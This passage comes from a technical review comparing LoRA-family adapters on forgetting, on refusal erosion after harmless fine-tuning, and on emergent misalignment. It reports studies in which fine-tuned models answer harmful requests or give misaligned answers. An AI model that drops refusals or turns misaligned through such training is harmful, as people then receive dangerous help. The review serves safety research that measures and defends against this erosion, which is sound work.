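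PiSSA's 22-point loss is far too large to be that kind of noise. But PiSSA was probably training well above its best learning rate in *PEFT-Arena*. The benchmark trained every adapter at 0.0002, and PiSSA generally needs a lower rate than LoRA. When Li and colleagues searched for PiSSA's best rate on maths with the same model, they chose 0.00003, nearly seven times lower, at all three adapter sizes. The comparison is only approximate because they used batches of 32 examples instead of 256, and larger batches often allow higher rates.

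The other PiSSA results there also look more like failed training than ordinary forgetting. On medical questions, the Qwen model's score on the task itself fell from 46.36% to 26.16%. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model, PiSSA lowered the maths score from 27.80% to 0.67% and the general score from 53.03% to 9.74%. Because training lowered scores on the skill it was supposed to teach, these results are weak evidence of how much PiSSA would forget at a suitable learning rate. With a single run, we also can't tell how often such a collapse would happen.

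Another problem is that a low general score doesn't always mean a model has forgotten something. The PiSSA model trained on maths scored 72.3% on MATH-500, a set of fairly hard problems, but only 16.3% on GSM8K, a much easier set that the researchers used as an extra test of general ability. Since the model could solve the harder problems, it had not forgotten how to solve the easier ones. The training answers ran to as many as 8,192 tokens, while the main general tests allowed a context of only 1,024, so models that had learned to reason at length may have run out of room before answering.

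The form of the answers may also affect the scores. After training on maths with LoRA at rank 4, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 11.6% on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would give about 50%. Most of its answers were probably in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. Such a change in behaviour would annoy a user, but it differs from a loss of knowledge, and the benchmark's general scores mix the two.

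### Tuned learning rates and repeated runs

Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method and repeated every setting three times, which removes the two main weaknesses of *PEFT-Arena*. They tested LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA, OFT and HRA. Like OFT, HRA multiplies each pretrained matrix by an orthogonal matrix, but it builds that matrix from a series of reflections. Six of the 12 settings were on maths, two on coding and four on generating pictures of a cat. For the language models, they measured forgetting on 200 Wikipedia documents.

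LoRA forgot least in nine of the 12 settings. If the six methods forgot equally, each would come first in two settings on average. OFT, MiLoRA and HRA each came first once, and DoRA and PiSSA never did. The researchers also ranked the methods in each setting from 1 (least forgetting) to 6. The average ranks were 1.58 for LoRA, 2.75 for DoRA, 3.42 for both MiLoRA and HRA, 4.58 for OFT and 5.25 for PiSSA.

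The differences were clear when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on coding. Forgetting is measured by the rise in loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Li and colleagues multiply the coding figures by 1,000, so a rise of 43.0 in their table means 0.0430 per token. If the logarithm is natural, as is standard, the exponential of the loss is the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A rise of 0.0430 in loss therefore increases perplexity by 4.4%, since exp(0.0430) is 1.044.

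The next table applies this conversion to each method and combines the two coding tests, which have 542 problems in total. The model solved 244 of them before training.

| Method | Learning rate | Problems solved, average | Rise in loss, thousandths | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.0003 | 268 | 10.7 | 1.1% |
| DoRA | 0.0003 | 274 | 13.5 | 1.4% |
| HRA | 0.001 | 269 | 15.1 | 1.5% |
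| MiLoRA | 0.0003 | 266 | 22.6 | 2.3% |
| OFT | 0.0003 | 270 | 25.0 | 2.5% |
| PiSSA | 0.0001 | 270 | 43.0 | 4.4% |

Only LoRA and DoRA are on the frontier here. DoRA solved more problems than every other method and forgot less than all of them except LoRA. PiSSA solved about as many problems as LoRA, but its loss rose four times as much. For each of the four methods in the LoRA family, the rise in loss had a standard deviation of at most 0.0015 between runs, so chance differences between seeds don't explain the order.

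None of these rises is large, and a reader might not notice a 4.4% increase in perplexity in the model's output. The gap between LoRA and PiSSA was wider on maths. With the middle adapter size on Llama, perplexity rose by 3.8% after LoRA and 16.4% after PiSSA, and PiSSA also scored 1.7 points lower on the maths test.

Choosing the learning rate by task score works well for comparing task scores, but less well for comparing forgetting. On some models LoRA scores about the same over a wide range of rates, and forgetting can vary greatly within that range. On maths with Qwen, the search picked a rate of 0.001 for LoRA at the smallest size and 0.00001 at the middle size. The test scores were almost equal, at 83.07% and 83.22%, but the rise in loss was about twelve times larger at the smallest size (0.0237 against 0.0020). The smallest size is one of the three settings where LoRA did not forget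 least, and it forgot most there.

To check whether the choice of learning rate explained their results, Li and colleagues also compared the methods at the same rates and adapter sizes. PiSSA caused the most forgetting in all 29 complete maths comparisons and all 10 coding comparisons, and in all 117 comparisons between individual runs. A 30th maths comparison was incomplete because one PiSSA run diverged. On the cat pictures, PiSSA changed unrelated images most in 21 of 32 comparisons and was among the worst two in the rest.

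This rules out the objection that PiSSA merely received higher learning rates. PiSSA might still take larger effective steps at the same rate and so end up further along the same frontier. The strongest evidence against this comes from plots of every configuration the researchers tried, including those that tuning did not select. The plots cover 89 configurations for Qwen on maths, 90 for Llama on maths and 192 for the cat pictures. No PiSSA configuration was on the combined frontier in any of them. If PiSSA were only further along the frontier, its runs at low rates should have appeared there. The lowest rate tried on the language models was 0.00001, so a still lower one might have done better, but tuning always chose a rate above that minimum for PiSSA on maths.

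The researchers also checked in several other ways whether LoRA forgets least. In one check, they chose the learning rate using two of the three runs and measured forgetting on the third. LoRA forgot least in eight of 12 settings, and its average rank was 2.08, compared with 2.50 for DoRA. They also gave each combination of model and task equal weight, left out one model or one setting at a time, and looked at individual seeds. In every check, LoRA forgot least in more settings than any other method did. Its lead over DoRA in average rank was less secure. When the learning rate was chosen on the other runs, DoRA had the better average rank if the image generator was left out, and also in three of nine combinations of seeds.

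### Where the two studies disagree

Both *PEFT-Arena* and Li and colleagues found that PiSSA forgets more than LoRA. In *PEFT-Arena*, PiSSA had the lowest general score of the LoRA variants on both models and both subjects, although the learning rate exaggerated the loss. Li and colleagues' finding is more informative because it held at tuned learning rates, at matched learning rates and across the frontier. It also fits their experiments on individual parts of the weight matrices, in which restoring the dominant components reduced forgetting more than restoring any others.

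The two studies disagree about OFT. *PEFT-Arena* concludes that OFT has the best trade-off frontier, and with a block size of 32, it beat LoRA at all four ranks on both maths and general scores. In Li and colleagues' experiments, only PiSSA had a worse average ranking for forgetting than OFT.

The learning rate may again explain part of the disagreement. On maths with Qwen, Li and colleagues chose rates of 0.0001 or 0.0003 for OFT, on either side of the benchmark's shared rate of 0.0002. For LoRA, two of their three choices were 0.00001 and 0.00003. The benchmark may therefore have trained OFT close to its best rate and LoRA at too high a rate. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, LoRA's maths score fell below its starting value at every rank, which makes LoRA a weak baseline there.

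OFT's lead on maths with Qwen also depends heavily on one run. Doubling the block size from 32 to 64 lowered the general score from 44.37% to 35.97% and did not improve the maths score. With a block size of 16, OFT matched the maths score of LoRA at rank 4, and its general score was only 0.9 points higher. OFT's advantage was more consistent on medical questions, which is a reason not to dismiss the benchmark's result altogether.

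Two valid measures of forgetting can also rank methods differently. Li and colleagues trained the image generator on 28 different objects with LoRA and with OFT. At every adapter size, LoRA's finished pictures of unrelated subjects stayed closer than OFT's to the original model's for at least 23 of the 28 objects. But when the researchers gave the models fixed, partly noisy versions of ordinary photographs, OFT predicted how to remove the noise more accurately at three of the four sizes. Loss on Wikipedia text and scores on question-answering tests could also rank methods differently. Neither study measured whether language models still refuse harmful requests.

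### MiLoRA's claim to forget less

Wang and colleagues designed MiLoRA to protect the knowledge in the dominant components, and they credit this protection for some of its task results. On FollowBench, which tests models on instructions with increasing numbers of constraints, MiLoRA scored 20.8% at the hardest level and LoRA scored 14.3%. They suggest the difference is likely due to better retention.

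That is indirect evidence, since better learning would also raise the score. LoRA did better at the two easiest levels, and Wang and colleagues did not tune the learning rates.

Direct measurements go against the claim. In *PEFT-Arena*, MiLoRA retained less general ability than LoRA in three of the four combinations of model and subject, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and more in the fourth, by 1.2 points, but these gaps are within the noise. Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence. In their tests, MiLoRA forgot more than LoRA in 11 of 12 settings, and in the exception LoRA trained at an unusually high learning rate of 0.001.

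In eight of those 11 settings, the search chose the same learning rate for LoRA and MiLoRA. In the seven that involved language models, loss rose 1.7 to 2.5 times as much with MiLoRA as with LoRA. In the eighth, on the cat pictures, MiLoRA changed unrelated images about 1.2 times as much as LoRA did. This is probably because both of MiLoRA's matrices start non-zero and so change the weights from the first step, and those changes need not stay within the small components. A lower learning rate might reduce MiLoRA's forgetting to LoRA's level, but it would then be unclear what the special start had contributed.

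The choice of components does seem to affect forgetting when the adapter starts from part of the pretrained matrix. MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest components, forgot less than PiSSA in 11 of the 12 settings. Its start may therefore avoid some of the forgetting that PiSSA causes, but may not improve on LoRA's start, which takes nothing out of the matrix. However, on one dataset in *Least but not Last* (2026), which favours starting from intermediate components, both MiLoRA's and PiSSA's starts appear to cause less forgetting than plain LoRA.

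### Which variants shift the frontier

Of the variants, PiSSA has the best evidence of changing how much a model forgets. At the same task score, a model trained with PiSSA usually loses more general ability than one trained with LoRA, and no learning rate in Li and colleagues' search eliminated the extra loss.

MiLoRA also did worse than LoRA on Llama. In all four language settings, it learned only negligibly less on average but forgot substantially more. It is less clear than for PiSSA whether MiLoRA could match LoRA's best tradeoff between learning and forgetting at a different learning rate.

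DoRA seems to have the same tradeoff between learning and forgetting as LoRA. In the three maths settings on Llama, where both used a learning rate of 0.0003, DoRA's loss rose 5 to 10% more than LoRA's, and DoRA scored lower in two of the three. On coding, DoRA learned a little more and forgot a little more. The coding result looks like what a slightly longer or stronger LoRA run would produce, although nobody has tested whether such a run would match it exactly.

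Neither study tested LoRA+ or rsLoRA, but under Adam they can't extend the frontier, because plain LoRA with a different alpha can produce the same models. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that alpha alone can change how much a model forgets, so a search for LoRA's frontier should vary alpha along with the learning rate.

VeRA is the hardest variant to judge. After maths training, it kept Qwen's general score intact but gained 4.1 points on maths, compared with 7.2 for LoRA. An undertrained LoRA model would also forget little. After medical training, VeRA's general score stayed level, but its medical score fell by 17.9 points. On Llama, its general score fell by 6.2 points after maths training. These results don't show that VeRA forgets less than LoRA for the same amount of learning. A fair test would train LoRA at lower learning rates or for fewer steps until it learned as little as VeRA,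 and then compare their general scores.

Other training choices can affect forgetting more than switching between LoRA, DoRA and MiLoRA. *PEFT-Arena* also trained Qwen with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. LoRA at rank 8 then scored 46.93% on maths and 48.27% on the general tests, compared with 42.47% and 39.22% when the same kind of adapter was trained on written solutions. The learning rate for reinforcement learning was 20 times lower, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole difference. After reinforcement learning on medicine, the general score still fell by 4.2 points.

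Forgetting can also be reduced after training. With LoRA and similar methods, multiplying the net update by a number between 0 and 1 moves the weights part of the way back to the pretrained model. *PEFT-Arena* reports that this often recovered general ability while keeping much of what the model had learned. The equivalent for OFT is to reduce the strength of the rotation, and doing so with a factor of 0.4 raised the maths score from 46.93% to 48.10% and the general score from 44.37% to 47.53%. Since the scaled-back model beat the finished one on both scores, a benchmark that compares only finished models may partly be ranking methods by how far each one overshot the best trade-off.

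## Safety experiments that compared several adapter methods

Several safety studies have compared adapter methods by measuring refusals, which the studies of forgetting didn't measure. One trained the same models with LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA, while others compared LoRA with methods that work quite differently.

### An early comparison and its settings

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that training on harmless data can weaken refusals. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had taught to refuse harmful requests, on about 50,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset. They then gave the model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5. Their harmful response rate is the share of responses rated 5, meaning the model fully complied.

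The rate of harmful responses was 0.3% before training. After one pass through Alpaca, it was 16.1% with full fine-tuning, 25.2% with LoRA, 26.4% with LLaMA-Adapter and 24.8% with prefix tuning. LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning leave the weight matrices unchanged and train extra vectors that the attention layers process alongside the input. All four methods weakened refusals, and the three adapter methods differed by only about five responses out of 330.

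Full fine-tuning looks safer than LoRA here, but the methods ran with different settings. Qi and colleagues followed the official recommendations for each one. The learning rate was 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.01 for the other two, and the batch size was 128 for full fine-tuning and 16 for the rest. They also repeated full fine-tuning with other settings, which gave these harmful response rates:

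| Batch size | Learning rate 0.00002 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
| 128 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

At LoRA's batch size of 16, full fine-tuning reached 23.6%, within two points of LoRA. Also raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.5 brought the rate to 46.4%, well above every adapter method. Changing these two settings could move the rate by 30 points, so the original nine-point gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is poor evidence that either method is safer. Training for longer had much less effect. With full fine-tuning, the rate was 16.1% after one epoch, 16.7% after three and 13.0% after five.

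### LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA on the same models

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with two of its variants under shared settings. The researchers trained four models for one epoch on Alpaca at ranks 16 and 32, with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a batch size of 16 throughout. They tested the models on about 156 harmful requests, 30% of the 520 in AdvBench, and used Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, to judge the responses. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, so each figure below may come from a single trained model.

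| Model | Before training | Rank | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 16 | 23.7% | 23.7% | 31.7% |
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 32 | 31.7% | 25.3% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 16 | 15.7% | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 32 | 13.8% | 16.7% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4% | 16 | 11.7% | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | 1.4% | 32 | 8.7% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
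| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 16 | 82.5% | 64.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 32 | 71.7% | 66.7% | 86.9% |

All 24 combinations of model, rank and method gave more harmful responses than the original model. Researchers testing only whether harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals would have found that it does, whichever of the three methods they used.

The size of the effect is less stable. In the most extreme cases, switching from LoRA to another method roughly doubled or halved the increase in harmful responses. On Llama-3.1 at rank 32, LoRA raised the harmful response rate by 7.3 points and PiSSA raised it by 13.1. On Mistral at rank 16, LoRA raised it by 34.7 points and DoRA by 16.7.

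PiSSA's rate was higher than LoRA's in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 15.2 points, with a median gap of about 4. DoRA's rate was higher than LoRA's in three comparisons, lower in four and equal in one. DoRA's average is three points below LoRA's, but almost all of that difference comes from Mistral, which already answered nearly half of the harmful requests before training.

Changing the rank gives a rough idea of how much these figures can vary for reasons other than the choice of method. Raising LoRA's rank from 16 to 32 increased its harmful response rate by 8.0 points on the first model in the table and reduced it by 1.9, 3.0 and 10.8 points on the others. These changes differ in direction and are as large as most of the gaps between methods, so a single gap between PiSSA and LoRA is weak evidence. Eight gaps in the same direction are more convincing, since they would all go that way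 by chance only once in 256 times if each were an independent coin flip. But the comparisons aren't independent, because they share the training data and the test requests, and three of the four models are closely related.

### Whether PiSSA itself weakens refusals more

The main reason for doubt is that Li, Si and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0002, for PiSSA and LoRA. Lee and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate for task accuracy was 1.8 to 10 times PiSSA's, and at 0.0002 PiSSA lost 22 points of general ability in *PEFT-Arena*. Qi and colleagues found that a learning rate 2.5 times as high roughly doubled the harmful response rate at every batch size. PiSSA's harmful response rate in the table above is never more than 1.7 times LoRA's. Qi and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which may respond differently to the learning rate than adapters do, but a poorly matched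 learning rate could plausibly account for the whole gap.

Some of the gap may also remain after tuning. Li, Lu and Liu found that PiSSA made models forget more than LoRA did, even when each method's learning rate was tuned separately. If fine-tuning affects refusals in the same way, PiSSA would weaken them more too. This is a guess, because predicting Wikipedia text, which they measured, is very different from refusing harmful requests.

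Li, Si and colleagues didn't report how well the models in the table had learned from Alpaca, so PiSSA's models may also simply have learned more. In a second experiment, they trained Llama-2-chat-7B on 15,000 commonsense questions and did measure task accuracy, averaging it over eight question sets.

| Rank | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful | DoRA: accuracy | DoRA: harmful | PiSSA: accuracy | PiSSA: harmful |
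|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59.2% | 7.8% | 61.3% | 2.9% | 61.2% | 5.8% |
| 32 | 60.5% | 5.8% | 61.9% | 7.8% | 61.9% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 62.8% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 9.4% | 65.9% | 10.1% |

All nine trained models were again more harmful than the original, but the order of the methods changed. At rank 16, LoRA was the most harmful and DoRA the least. At ranks 32 and 64, PiSSA was the most harmful and LoRA the least. The gaps were only a few responses. At rank 64, PiSSA's model gave two or three more harmful responses than LoRA's and was three points more accurate. DoRA's harmful response rate rose from 2.9% to 7.8% between ranks 16 and 32, while its accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, so the data can't support a ranking of the methods.

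The choice of harmless training data affected the harmful response rate more than the choice of adapter did. With rank-16 LoRA, Llama-2-chat-7B had a harmful response rate of 23.7% after training on Alpaca and 7.8% after training on the commonsense questions. At rank 32, the rates were 31.7% and 5.8%. The largest gap between adapter methods on this model, for the same data and rank, was 10.4 percentage points.

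### A start and a filter meant to protect refusals

The SaLoRA paper mainly introduces a LoRA variant designed to preserve refusals. Li, Si and colleagues first examined what ordinary fine-tuning changes inside Llama-2-chat-7B. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to distinguish harmful requests followed by refusals from benign exchanges. When they applied the same probe to models fine-tuned with LoRA, its accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer.

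The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had changed the features that trigger refusals. The probe results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because a probe fitted to one model can also fail on another when the activations have shifted without affecting the model's behaviour.

They also offer a mathematical argument for why harmless data would disturb these features. The gradient for a weight matrix is a product of two things: the gradient for the layer's outputs, and the inputs the layer received. Suppose that some part of the matrix, Ws, supports refusals, and that harmless inputs X also activate it. The gradient will then generally overlap with Ws, and they derive a lower bound on the overlap:

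```
size of Ws·(weight gradient)ᵀ  ≥  σmin · (size of Ws·X)
```

Here σmin is the smallest singular value of the output gradient. The argument concerns the gradient for the whole weight matrix, so it applies to every adapter method and gives no reason to expect one to be safer than another. The guaranteed overlap is also zero when a batch contains more tokens than the layer has outputs, because some combination of tokens must then cancel out in the gradient. Even a large overlap wouldn't show that training weakens refusals, since a change to Ws could also strengthen them.

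SaLoRA responds by placing a fixed filter, C, after the adapter:

```
h     = W_res·x + C·B·A·x
C     = I − U·Uᵀ
W_res = W0 − C·B0·A0
```

To find U, the researchers run about 300 harmful requests and their refusals through the model and take the SVD of the layer's outputs. The columns of U are the 32 directions in which those outputs are strongest. Multiplying by C removes the components along these directions.

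Suppose a two-output layer has the protected direction (1, 1). C then has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If a training update would add 1 to the top left entry of the weight matrix, the filter changes this to +0.5 in that entry and −0.5 in the one below it. The two cancel along (1, 1), so for a given input the layer's output in that direction stays the same.

SaLoRA keeps this restriction throughout training, whereas MiLoRA only sets the adapter's initial weights, which training can then change freely. SaLoRA's protection is still incomplete because changes in earlier layers alter the inputs to later layers.

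The filter makes the task harder to learn, so Li, Si and colleagues also changed the adapter's starting values. They took PiSSA's starting matrices and projected B0 onto the output directions that are most active on the task data. When they kept the filter but used LoRA's usual starting values, commonsense accuracy fell below plain LoRA's. As with PiSSA, the net update can have rank up to 2r, so a saved SaLoRA adapter takes twice as much storage as a LoRA one.

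With SaLoRA, the three Llama models had harmful response rates between 1.4% and 4.4% after training on Alpaca. Mistral's rates were 31.7% and 36.5%, below its 47.8% before training. In the commonsense experiment, SaLoRA's harmful response rates were 0.0%, 1.4% and 0.7% at ranks 16, 32 and 64. Its average accuracy was higher than LoRA's at all three ranks, although at rank 32 the whole advantage came from one question set, HellaSwag.

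These are large improvements, but the researchers built SaLoRA's filter from the other 70% of AdvBench, so the test requests closely resembled those used to design it. LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA didn't have this advantage because they used no safety data. The results are good evidence that SaLoRA defends against this kind of request, but they don't show how much the starting matrices alone affect refusals. The paper doesn't report harmful response rates for the filter combined with LoRA's usual start, which would help separate the filter's effect from that of the starting matrices. Still, SaLoRA's start is a modified version of PiSSA's, so starting near the dominant components doesn't have to produce a high harmful response rate.

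### Methods that differ more from LoRA

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared LoRA with IA3, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which are outside the LoRA family. It used the four methods to train four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on harmless conversations. IA3 learns vectors that rescale some of the activations inside each layer. In the attention layers, this is equivalent to rescaling rows of the weight matrices, so IA3 resembles DoRA's magnitudes without the low-rank part. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning train an artificial prompt that goes in front of the real one.

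They repeated each setting three times, which produced 264 models. They removed 10 that failed to run properly and 19 whose conversational ability had dropped sharply, then analyzed the remaining 235. They tested these models on the same kind of benchmark as the 2023 study, with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and used Llama Guard 2 to judge the responses. The safety score is the percentage of responses judged safe.

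Across all 235 models, the safety score fell by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA3 tended to preserve or slightly improve safety, while the prompt-based methods tended to reduce it. P-Tuning lowered the average score in all 11 categories of harm and Prompt-Tuning in seven. IA3's scores varied least, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points across its models, compared with 10.9 for P-Tuning.

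So here, unlike in the SaLoRA experiments, even the direction of the effect could depend on the method. But prompt-based methods differ from LoRA much more than DoRA or PiSSA does, so their poor results give little reason to expect a similar reversal within the LoRA family.

The base model also mattered a great deal. Llama began with a safety score of 93.9% and stayed fairly stable. Gemma began at 92.1% and was the only model whose score fell significantly on average. Mistral began at 55.2% and varied most, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points. LoRA and IA3 often made Mistral safer in this study, but LoRA made it much less safe in the SaLoRA experiments. Both studies used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, so the base model can't explain the disagreement, but they differed in training data, rank, learning rate, judge and test requests.

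Taraghi and colleagues compared learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.001 and found only small effects. This seems to conflict with the earlier result for full fine-tuning, where a much smaller change in learning rate doubled the harmful response rate. One possible reason is that Taraghi and colleagues excluded models that broke down, which happened mainly at high learning rates or with particular combinations of method and dataset. Excluding them makes sense for judging models that someone might use, but it may have removed some of the learning rate's effect from the results.

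The shared learning rates also make the methods harder to compare. At 0.00002, IA3 may barely have changed the model, which would leave its refusals intact. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately trained models on unsafe answers. IA3 again shifted safety the least, while LoRA and its variants QLoRA and AdaLoRA shifted it more.

The ordering of the methods stayed the same when GPT-4.1 judged selected responses, and changing LoRA's rank altered the size of the effects but not the broad pattern. In another 96 models trained on coding tasks, safety fell significantly from the original level, but by about as much as in matched models trained on conversations. LoRA and IA3 usually remained safer than the prompt-based methods.

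### Why a safety score needs a task score beside it

A fine-tuning method can look safe because the model learned almost nothing from it. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model performs the new task before comparing safety. They trained two Llama and two Qwen models on tasks with checkable answers, using LoRA at ranks 16 and 64. They applied the adapters either to two kinds of attention matrix or to all linear layers, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They then tested safety with 1,840 harmful requests from four sources.

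Task accuracy alone was not enough to judge a checkpoint's safety. The table gives results for the most accurate LoRA checkpoint of Qwen3-4B on each task, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Training task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Harmful rate before | Harmful rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, maths problems | 57.7% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Science10k, science questions with reasoning | 29.5% | 75.3% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
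| ARC, multiple-choice science | 78.2% | 86.9% | 27.0% | 48.7% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 87.2% | 90.1% | 27.0% | 5.2% |

Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and when the researchers read the responses, they found that some models were answering harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. This made the model appear much more dangerous after training on ARC, when it had instead become worse at holding a conversation.

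Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring coherence too. They use perplexity, with the small language model GPT-2 scoring how predictable the responses are. Their finding is also relevant to the commonsense results for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA. Those experiments included ARC and BoolQ among their eight question sets and again used Llama Guard 3 as the judge, but the paper reporting them gives no measure of coherence for the responses to harmful requests. A difference of a few points between adapters could partly reflect how often each model gave an answer that the classifier couldn't interpret.

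The result can also depend on when researchers test a model. Harmful response rates generally rose during the first one or two epochs and then fell, while task accuracy kept improving. If one adapter learns faster than another at the same learning rate, testing both after one epoch could measure them at different points on this curve. The SaLoRA paper used one epoch for every LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA model it trained on Alpaca.

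Training can appear to make a model safer on one test and less safe on another. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench requests, but more often on BeaverTails-Intent requests. Results also depend on the judge. A second classifier, which checks whether the model complied with a request, flagged more responses than Llama Guard did, because a model can engage with a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. On the smallest Llama model, the rates from the two classifiers often moved in opposite directions during training.

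A checkpoint selected only for safety can be much less accurate. On GSM8K, the safest Llama-3.1-8B checkpoint made with Safe LoRA, a defence that adjusts a trained adapter, had a harmful response rate of 2.5% and an accuracy of 49.7%. The most accurate plain LoRA checkpoint had a harmful response rate of 6.9% and an accuracy of 68.5%.

### Adapter settings in studies of emergent misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment test whether a model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions, while refusal experiments test whether it answers harmful requests. The two problems don't necessarily occur together. *An Emergent Mirage* reproduced emergent misalignment but found no strong sign of it on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. The refusal results for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA therefore don't show how these adapters would compare on emergent misalignment.

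That study trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 questions about personal finance, each with a risky and a safe answer. In one sequence, the researchers trained the model on risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again. In the other, the order was safe, risky, safe. They asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and counted a response as misaligned if another model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsense of the kind that Llama Guard misclassified.

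With both the rank-1 and rank-32 adapters, misalignment rose soon after training on risky answers began and dropped sharply after only about 40 safe examples. This suggests the effect doesn't depend on a particular adapter size. The result is weaker evidence about rank itself, because the rank-1 adapter's larger scale and higher learning rate may have made up for its lower rank.

The length of the training answers had a clearer effect than the adapter. In the first experiments, a model trained on safe answers seemed harder to misalign again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the effect disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar. If they had compared two adapters using only the original data, both might have shown the same misleading result.

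*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, whose models used rsLoRA at rank 32, varied the data much more systematically. It combined each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with each of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) to make 12 narrow training sets of 4,100 prompts each. Misalignment spread more readily to new subjects than to new tasks. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring was often misaligned when tutoring in other subjects, but less often when asked for a critique. The main results came from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and results from Llama and OLMo models supported them.

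The study also compared ways of passing misalignment from a misaligned teacher model to a student. The student became considerably more misaligned when it learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token than when it trained on the teacher's written answers. This held even when the student wrote the answers and the teacher only scored them.

Neither study tested DoRA, PiSSA, LoRA+ or VeRA. The first compared two configurations of plain LoRA, and the second was designed to compare data and training signals. Their results therefore don't show whether a different starting point or form of update would change how far misalignment spreads.

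## Which safety conclusions a change of variant could overturn

None of the experiments that measured refusals with several LoRA variants tuned the learning rate separately for each one. The case that a change of variant could overturn a safety result therefore rests partly on an argument:

1. Variants still differ in how much they make a model forget after tuning.
2. Safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, is among the things a model can forget.
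3. So a change of variant can change the result of a safety experiment.

Li, Lu and Liu found that PiSSA forgets more than LoRA at both tuned and matched learning rates, so the claim about forgetting is well supported for PiSSA. The further claim that safe behaviour is among the things forgotten calls for more caution.

### Whether forgetting predicts refusals

Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. This also happens with plain LoRA, so it gives no reason to expect variants to differ. The argument that they do depends on a stronger claim, that a method which makes a model lose more general ability also weakens its refusals more.

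Li, Lu and Liu measured forgetting as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text, which is not a measure of refusal. The loss averages over every token in an article, and hardly any of those tokens relate to whether to help someone. A refusal often depends on the first few words of an answer, so training could change refusal or the Wikipedia loss without changing the other. They also trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are not tuned as assistants, so the models probably refused few requests to begin with.

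Some results suggest that refusals do not always track general forgetting. In the runs by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmful response rates generally rose for an epoch or two and then fell, for reasons they say are unclear. Biderman and colleagues found that general ability mostly kept falling as training went on. If refusals tracked general forgetting, they should have kept weakening too. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and data.

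Changes in the angles between the rows of a weight matrix have also failed as a proxy for forgetting. Methods such as OFT preserve these angles with the aim of retaining what the model knows. With the largest adapters on Llama, PiSSA changed the angles less than LoRA did, but Li, Lu and Liu found that it raised the loss on Wikipedia text more in every seed, by an average of 0.0646 compared with 0.0487 for LoRA.

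On the other side, Li, Si and colleagues found higher harmful response rates with PiSSA. The argument predicts this result, but the shared learning rate could explain it just as well.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would train one assistant model with each variant at several learning rates, then plot each run's harmful response rate against its rise in Wikipedia loss. If all the runs fell on one curve, forgetting would predict refusals whatever the variant. If PiSSA's runs fell on a separate curve, the variant would also affect refusals in some other way. If the runs followed no curve, the argument would fail. Until someone runs this test, we can conclude that a variant could change a safety result, but not how often or by how much, which depends on what the original safety experiment concluded.

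### That an effect exists

Changing the variant is probably least likely to overturn claims that an effect exists. In the SaLoRA experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals every time, whether the adapter was LoRA, DoRA or PiSSA.

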